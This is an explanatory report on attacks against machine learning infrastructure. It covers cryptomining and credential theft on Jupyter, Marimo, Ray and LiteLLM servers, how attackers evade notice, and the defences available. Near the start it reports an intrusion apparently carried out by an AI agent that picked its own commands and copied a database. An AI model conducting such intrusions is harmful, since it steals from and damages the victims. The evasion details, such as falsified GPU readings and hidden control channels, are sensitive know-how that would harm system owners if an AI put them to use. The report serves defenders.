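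*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May in which the attacker began collecting credentials 30 seconds after connecting to a Marimo server. About an hour later, the attacker used a stolen AWS key to fetch an SSH key, logged in to the machine that controlled access to the internal network, and copied a whole database in under two minutes. Clark, who works at Sysdig, concludes that an AI agent was choosing the commands as it went, partly because it copied tables from a database it had no information about, apparently by guessing their names.

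A person later did much the same by hand. *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a nine-hour session of more than 850 commands. The eight seconds in the headline are the time between a fresh connection and the login on the internal machine. The attacker had first connected about six hours earlier.

Sysdig argues that a data scientist's computer is especially valuable because it holds cloud credentials and has access to internal systems. If so, attackers have a reason other than GPUs to target machine learning teams.

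### What honeypots can and cannot show

Most of these accounts come from honeypots, which show what attackers try but not how many real machine learning clusters they took over. Neither Cado nor Aqua says how many victims Qubitstrike or the 2025 campaigns had. Aqua came closer to a count in an older survey, which found more than 70 JupyterLab servers on the internet, most of them without a login and already infected. Some may have been honeypots, though, and Aqua does not say how many belonged to machine learning teams.

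A honeypot's design also limits what it can record. *InferD* imitates Jupyter with prepared answers and never runs anything an attacker sends, which is safe but means it can't record what the attacker would have done next. Cado's honeypot gave the Qubitstrike attacker a working terminal, so Cado could follow the attack much further.

None of the reports mentions a honeypot with a GPU, so an attacker who looked around by hand and then started a CPU miner might have acted differently on a machine that had one. A script is stronger evidence of whether attackers look for GPUs, because it contains the instructions for every machine it may reach. Neither Bill nor Aqua Security describes a step that checks for a GPU, whereas the 2021 Kubeflow attack included such a step.

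*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) calls Jupyter the main gateway between AI researchers and supercomputers at academic institutions, so attackers could find valuable hardware through it. But Qubitstrike and both 2025 campaigns took place in years when GPU mining paid poorly, which is consistent with attackers wanting processors of any kind.

### Defences for notebooks

Matt Muir of Cado told Dark Reading that owners have two main defences, the notebook's login and a firewall that admits only approved addresses. Leaving the login token on would have stopped Sobolan, and probably Qubitstrike and the 2025 campaign that Cado reported. It would not have stopped the Marimo attacks, which used a flaw that bypassed the login. A firewall would have kept out all of these attackers, provided they had no foothold inside the network.

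Teams that need access from anywhere can put a separate login in front of the notebook. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes one such system, built by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. It gives each user an encrypted link with a token and stops others on the network from reading the user's password in transit. A login in front of Marimo would have blocked strangers from reaching the faulty terminal. Updating Marimo also fixes the flaw, but few owners install an update within ten hours of its release.

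Other measures limit the damage once someone is inside:

- **Running Jupyter without root rights.** The Qubitstrike script needed root to install its rootkit and change the SSH settings, so this would have made it easier to find and remove. The miner itself could still have run.
- **Keeping powerful credentials off the machine.** This would have done nothing against the miners, but it would have left the first Marimo attacker with little to steal and the May attacker without a way into the internal network.
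- **Restricting outgoing connections.** As with Kubeflow, this would have cut most of the miners off from their pools. It might not have stopped the downloads, because some of the programs came from GitHub and Hugging Face, which a data science team would probably approve.
- **Shutting down idle servers.** Cado Security recommends this. It works against a miner only if the system measures whether a person is using the notebook, since a miner keeps the processor busy.

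Two of Aqua Security's recommendations are less useful. One is to be suspicious of Python programs that keep the processor busy, but ordinary training jobs do that too. The other is to look for unknown users in Jupyter's nbsignatures database. According to Project Jupyter, that database records which notebooks' saved output the user trusts. It does not list accounts, so there could be an intruder even if the owner finds nothing odd there.

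## 2024 to 2026: attacks on Ray clusters and AI gateways

Ray had the same weakness as Kubeflow. Users can send code to a Ray cluster through a job interface in its web dashboard. The interface required no login, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run commands on the cluster's machines.

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that intruders had been using Ray's job interface since at least September 2023. Oligo named the weakness ShadowRay, and the name now also refers to the campaign.

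### The first ShadowRay campaign

The attackers first submitted a small job that made the cluster look up an internet address. The lookup notified them that the cluster had run their code and where to find the cluster. They then submitted jobs that downloaded miners or opened a remote command line. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, including some at medical companies and universities.

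The attackers mined on both CPUs and GPUs. They ran XMRig, a separate program for Zephyr (a coin that uses Monero's RandomX algorithm), and NBMiner, a GPU miner. One pool on Oligo's list is for Neurai, a coin mined on GPUs. The only sign of the attackers' earnings is one attacker's rank in a Zephyr pool, 148th of 3,216 miners, and Zephyr is best mined on CPUs.

Oligo estimated that the compromised machines were worth almost a billion dollars and argued that attackers chose them partly because GPUs were expensive and scarce. The estimate reflects what the computing power would cost to buy or rent, so it is a poor guide to what the attackers earned.

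Many clusters also held credentials for databases, cloud accounts and services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe. The job histories show that the attackers read files of hashed passwords. Oligo's evidence shows only that attackers could have taken most of the other credentials, but that is enough reason to replace them.

*ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks, repeats Oligo's description of the campaign as the first known exploitation of AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. That description is true only if the open Kubeflow dashboards of 2020 and 2021 don't count as flaws, but Ray's lack of a login was much the same problem.

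### Is a missing login a vulnerability?

In 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed four of them but not the fifth, the lack of a login (CVE-2023-48022).

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called the reports "bugs rather than vulnerabilities". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, and its documentation told owners to keep it on a trusted network. On this view, an owner who puts Ray on the public internet has made a mistake that Ray's developers cannot fix. According to Oligo, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have a login but postponed the work because it was complex and might break existing installations.

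Oligo replied that people expose Ray anyway. Industry experts it spoke to had not heard of the job interface, and Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections on every network the machine belongs to. That setting removes one barrier to public access, though a firewall can still block outsiders.

Oligo also objected that many security scanners skip the flaw because the official record labels it "disputed". Owners who relied on one of these scanners would have received no warning, and there was no fixed version for them to install.

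Anyscale was right that a login is no substitute for a private network, but it relied on every owner to read and follow the documentation. A login enabled by default, like Jupyter's token, would have protected owners who didn't.

Ray now has a token too, but owners have to turn it on. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a database entry that its maintainers still update, says users of version 2.52.0 and later "can choose to use token authentication". In October 2026, OSV rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Owners of older versions can put a separate login in front of the dashboard. In March 2024, Anyscale released a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. The company says the clusters it hosts for customers already require a login.

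### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025, other attackers were exploiting the same weakness on a larger scale. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, a second report from Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) trace the campaign to someone using the name IronErn440 and think it may have begun in September 2024.

The attackers found open clusters by using the same kind of test job as before. They could also read the error messages in Ray's job history, correct their programs and try again. Comments in the code suggest that they used a language model to write some of it.

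The attackers then used Ray's own scheduler to spread through each cluster. The scheduler normally decides which machine runs each task, but Ray also lets users choose the machine. The attackers' program got a list of all the working machines from Ray and sent a job to each one. It needed no further passwords or security flaws, because Ray is designed to distribute work across a cluster. The attackers also used compromised clusters to search the internet for more open dashboards.

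Some of the attackers' programs looked for machines with at least four processor cores, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. Another program counted the cluster's processors and GPUs, much like the reconnaissance container in the 2021 Kubeflow campaign. It then requested 60 percent of them, apparently to leave the owner's jobs enough capacity that nobody would investigate.

The evidence of GPU mining is uneven. In the first wave, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw a machine with 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle, and concluded that a hidden miner was using them. But an AI model loaded and waiting for requests would produce the same readings. They identify the miner as XMRig, connected to a Monero pool, but Monero is poorly suited to GPU mining.

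After GitLab, a code-sharing site, removed their files, the attackers moved to GitHub and began a second wave on 10 November. This time their script checked for an Nvidia GPU and used Rigel, a GPU miner. Lumelsky and Elbaz also list a pool for Zano, a coin mined on GPUs. GPU mining paid poorly in 2025, but it was still worthwhile for the attackers because they paid none of the costs.

CPUs remained important to attackers. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, and about 60 percent of it was running at full CPU capacity. Oligo estimates that renting a cluster of this kind costs $3 million to $4 million a year, or less than 50 cents an hour per machine. It puts the cost of a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines in that cluster probably had no such GPU.

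The attackers stole database credentials, and on one server they could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They also ran a tool that flooded other servers with connections on a port that mining pools often use, so the targets may have been rivals. Several groups were competing for the same clusters, stopping each other's miners and blocking each other's pools. GitHub blocked these attackers' account on 17 November, but they had a new one within two hours.

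### How many Ray servers are exposed?

Published counts of exposed Ray servers range from a few hundred to more than 230,000. Censys counted 315 affected machines worldwide on 28 March 2024 (*March 28, 2024*, 2024), when Oligo was reporting thousands of exposed servers. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz gave two figures in the same post, more than 230,000 in the introduction and over 200,000 later.

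Oligo's figure of thousands dates from 2024 and its figure of 230,000 from 2025, which partly explains the gap. The higher figure also counts all servers visible to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Some were honeypots, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Honeypots probably became more common after the publicity of 2024, which would exaggerate the growth. A caption in the 2025 post calls the increase tenfold, but growth from a few thousand to 230,000 would be much larger.

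The figure of 230,000 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the number of visible Ray servers. The number of real clusters that would have run a stranger's code is unknown. Even a far smaller number could matter, because a single cluster can contain a thousand machines.

### SANSAR and the search for GPUs

The clearest case of an attacker looking for GPUs is an intrusion that Elastic Security Labs, a software company's research team, observed in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that the attacker got in through an exposed Ray job agent, the component that starts jobs on a machine.

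The attacker used Ray jobs to list the machine's GPUs and send the list to an outside server, then opened a remote command line and added an SSH key. After gaining root access, the attacker installed a toolkit called SANSAR. The toolkit's main program controls two miners, XMRig for processors and SRBMiner-MULTI for GPUs, and starts whichever the attacker selects. The attacker also falsified the readings that show owners how hard their GPUs are working.

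Attackers who work this hard to hide GPU mining evidently expect to find GPUs and profit from them. Pearl had made GPU mining more profitable by October 2026, which may have added to the incentive, but attackers were already combining CPU and GPU mining before Pearl's network opened in late April. *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (Censys, 2026), which was already being updated on 8 April, describes attacks on ComfyUI, a tool for generating images with AI models. The attackers used XMRig to mine Monero on CPUs and lolMiner to mine Conflux on GPUs.

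### Checking for hidden GPU use

An owner cannot rely on readings from a machine that an attacker controls, and needs measurements from outside it. In ShadowRay 2.0, Ray's dashboard did not reliably show what the GPUs were doing, though it is unclear whether anyone had altered the readings.

Power use is the most direct sign of mining. A GPU uses much more electricity when it is mining than when it is idle, and a meter on the rack or power supply is much harder for an intruder to falsify than software on the server. The owner can compare the meter readings with a separately stored record of scheduled jobs and investigate any server that draws a lot of power with no jobs scheduled. This comparison is less useful on a busy cluster, where real jobs also keep power use high, and most cloud customers cannot see a power meter.

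Cloud customers can detect some cryptojacking by checking their bills. Charges rise if an attacker starts new servers or if the mining makes the system add servers automatically. But mining on a GPU server that the customer already rents by the month does not affect the bill, because the price is the same whether the GPUs are busy or idle.

Network records cover some of these gaps. In June 2026, the security company Darktrace caught a miner on an Amazon server because the server repeatedly contacted known mining systems, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). A list of known mining pools is not enough, because the ShadowRay 2.0 miners used encrypted connections that looked like ordinary secure web traffic, and SANSAR received its commands through Tor, which hides who is communicating with whom. An unexplained connection that stays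 open for days is suspicious even if the owner can't tell where it leads.

### PoeLLM and servers without GPUs

A campaign reported the month before SANSAR suggests the opposite. Since April 2026, malware called PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers, most in the United States and Western Europe. Markovic (2026) reports in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* that most of the infected servers appear to run vulnerable versions of AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds of others run Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which hosts code.

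LiteLLM is a gateway between a company's programs and AI models. It forwards each request to a model provider, stores the API keys for the company's accounts and can limit how much each team uses. The gateway doesn't need a GPU when the models run on the provider's computers. Ollama, by contrast, runs models on the owner's machine, often with a GPU.

Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, discovered PoeLLM and gave two reasons why attackers target AI servers. The servers can be a source of intelligence, and they are exposed to the internet with known flaws. The team did not mention GPUs. The attacker's searches fit this explanation. From May, they were mostly for the default ports of LiteLLM and Gotenberg, a PDF converter that someone looking for GPUs would have little reason to search for.

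PoeLLM is named after a poem on GitHub that infected servers use to find the attacker's control server. They convert four words from the poem into the four numbers of an IP address. The attacker can direct them to a new control server by editing the poem, which contains no link or code for a scanner to detect.

The infected servers mine cryptocurrency and search for new victims. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs calls them "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", meaning machines that relay an attacker's traffic to hide its origin. The malware could also let the attacker abuse the victims' AI models, but the researchers were still investigating whether anyone had used the servers for more than mining and scanning.

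### Mining and stolen keys on LiteLLM gateways

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway in which mining was only one aim. The attacker probably combined two flaws. One lets a logged-in user run commands through a LiteLLM test feature, and the other, in the web library Starlette, can let a stranger get past the login. PoeLLM targeted the same test feature.

The attacker first searched the gateway's settings for passwords, keys to AI providers and the address of its database. The attacker then checked for rival miners, changed a processor setting that speeds up RandomX and ran XMRig. Later, the attacker used the database details to copy more keys. Qubitstrike had also combined processor mining with credential theft, but a gateway is a more valuable target because it is designed to hold keys for a whole company. An attacker can use those keys to access AI models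 at the company's expense.

Microsoft investigated two similar intrusions. On RAGFlow, a system that lets language models search a company's documents, the attacker intercepted new provider keys and installed no miner. On Kestra, a tool for automating workflows, the attacker mined Monero with XMRig and collected data. None of the three cases involved a GPU miner.

Some attacks on gateways have little to do with AI. In June, Darktrace caught a miner on a server that was also running LiteLLM and had access to Amazon's hosted AI models. The attacker had guessed the login of an exposed SSH service, according to KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the abuse itself "ordinary" but considers the case important because of what else the server could reach.

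*33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers* reports about 33,000 exposed LiteLLM gateways in spring 2026, though many of these may have required a login. The security company Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, including mining and credential theft, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

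Microsoft recommends updating LiteLLM, keeping its management pages off the internet and blocking outgoing connections except to approved services. It also advises giving each team its own key with a spending limit, to cap the bill if a key is stolen. An owner who finds a miner on a gateway should replace every key the gateway held, because any keys the attacker copied will still work after the miner is removed.
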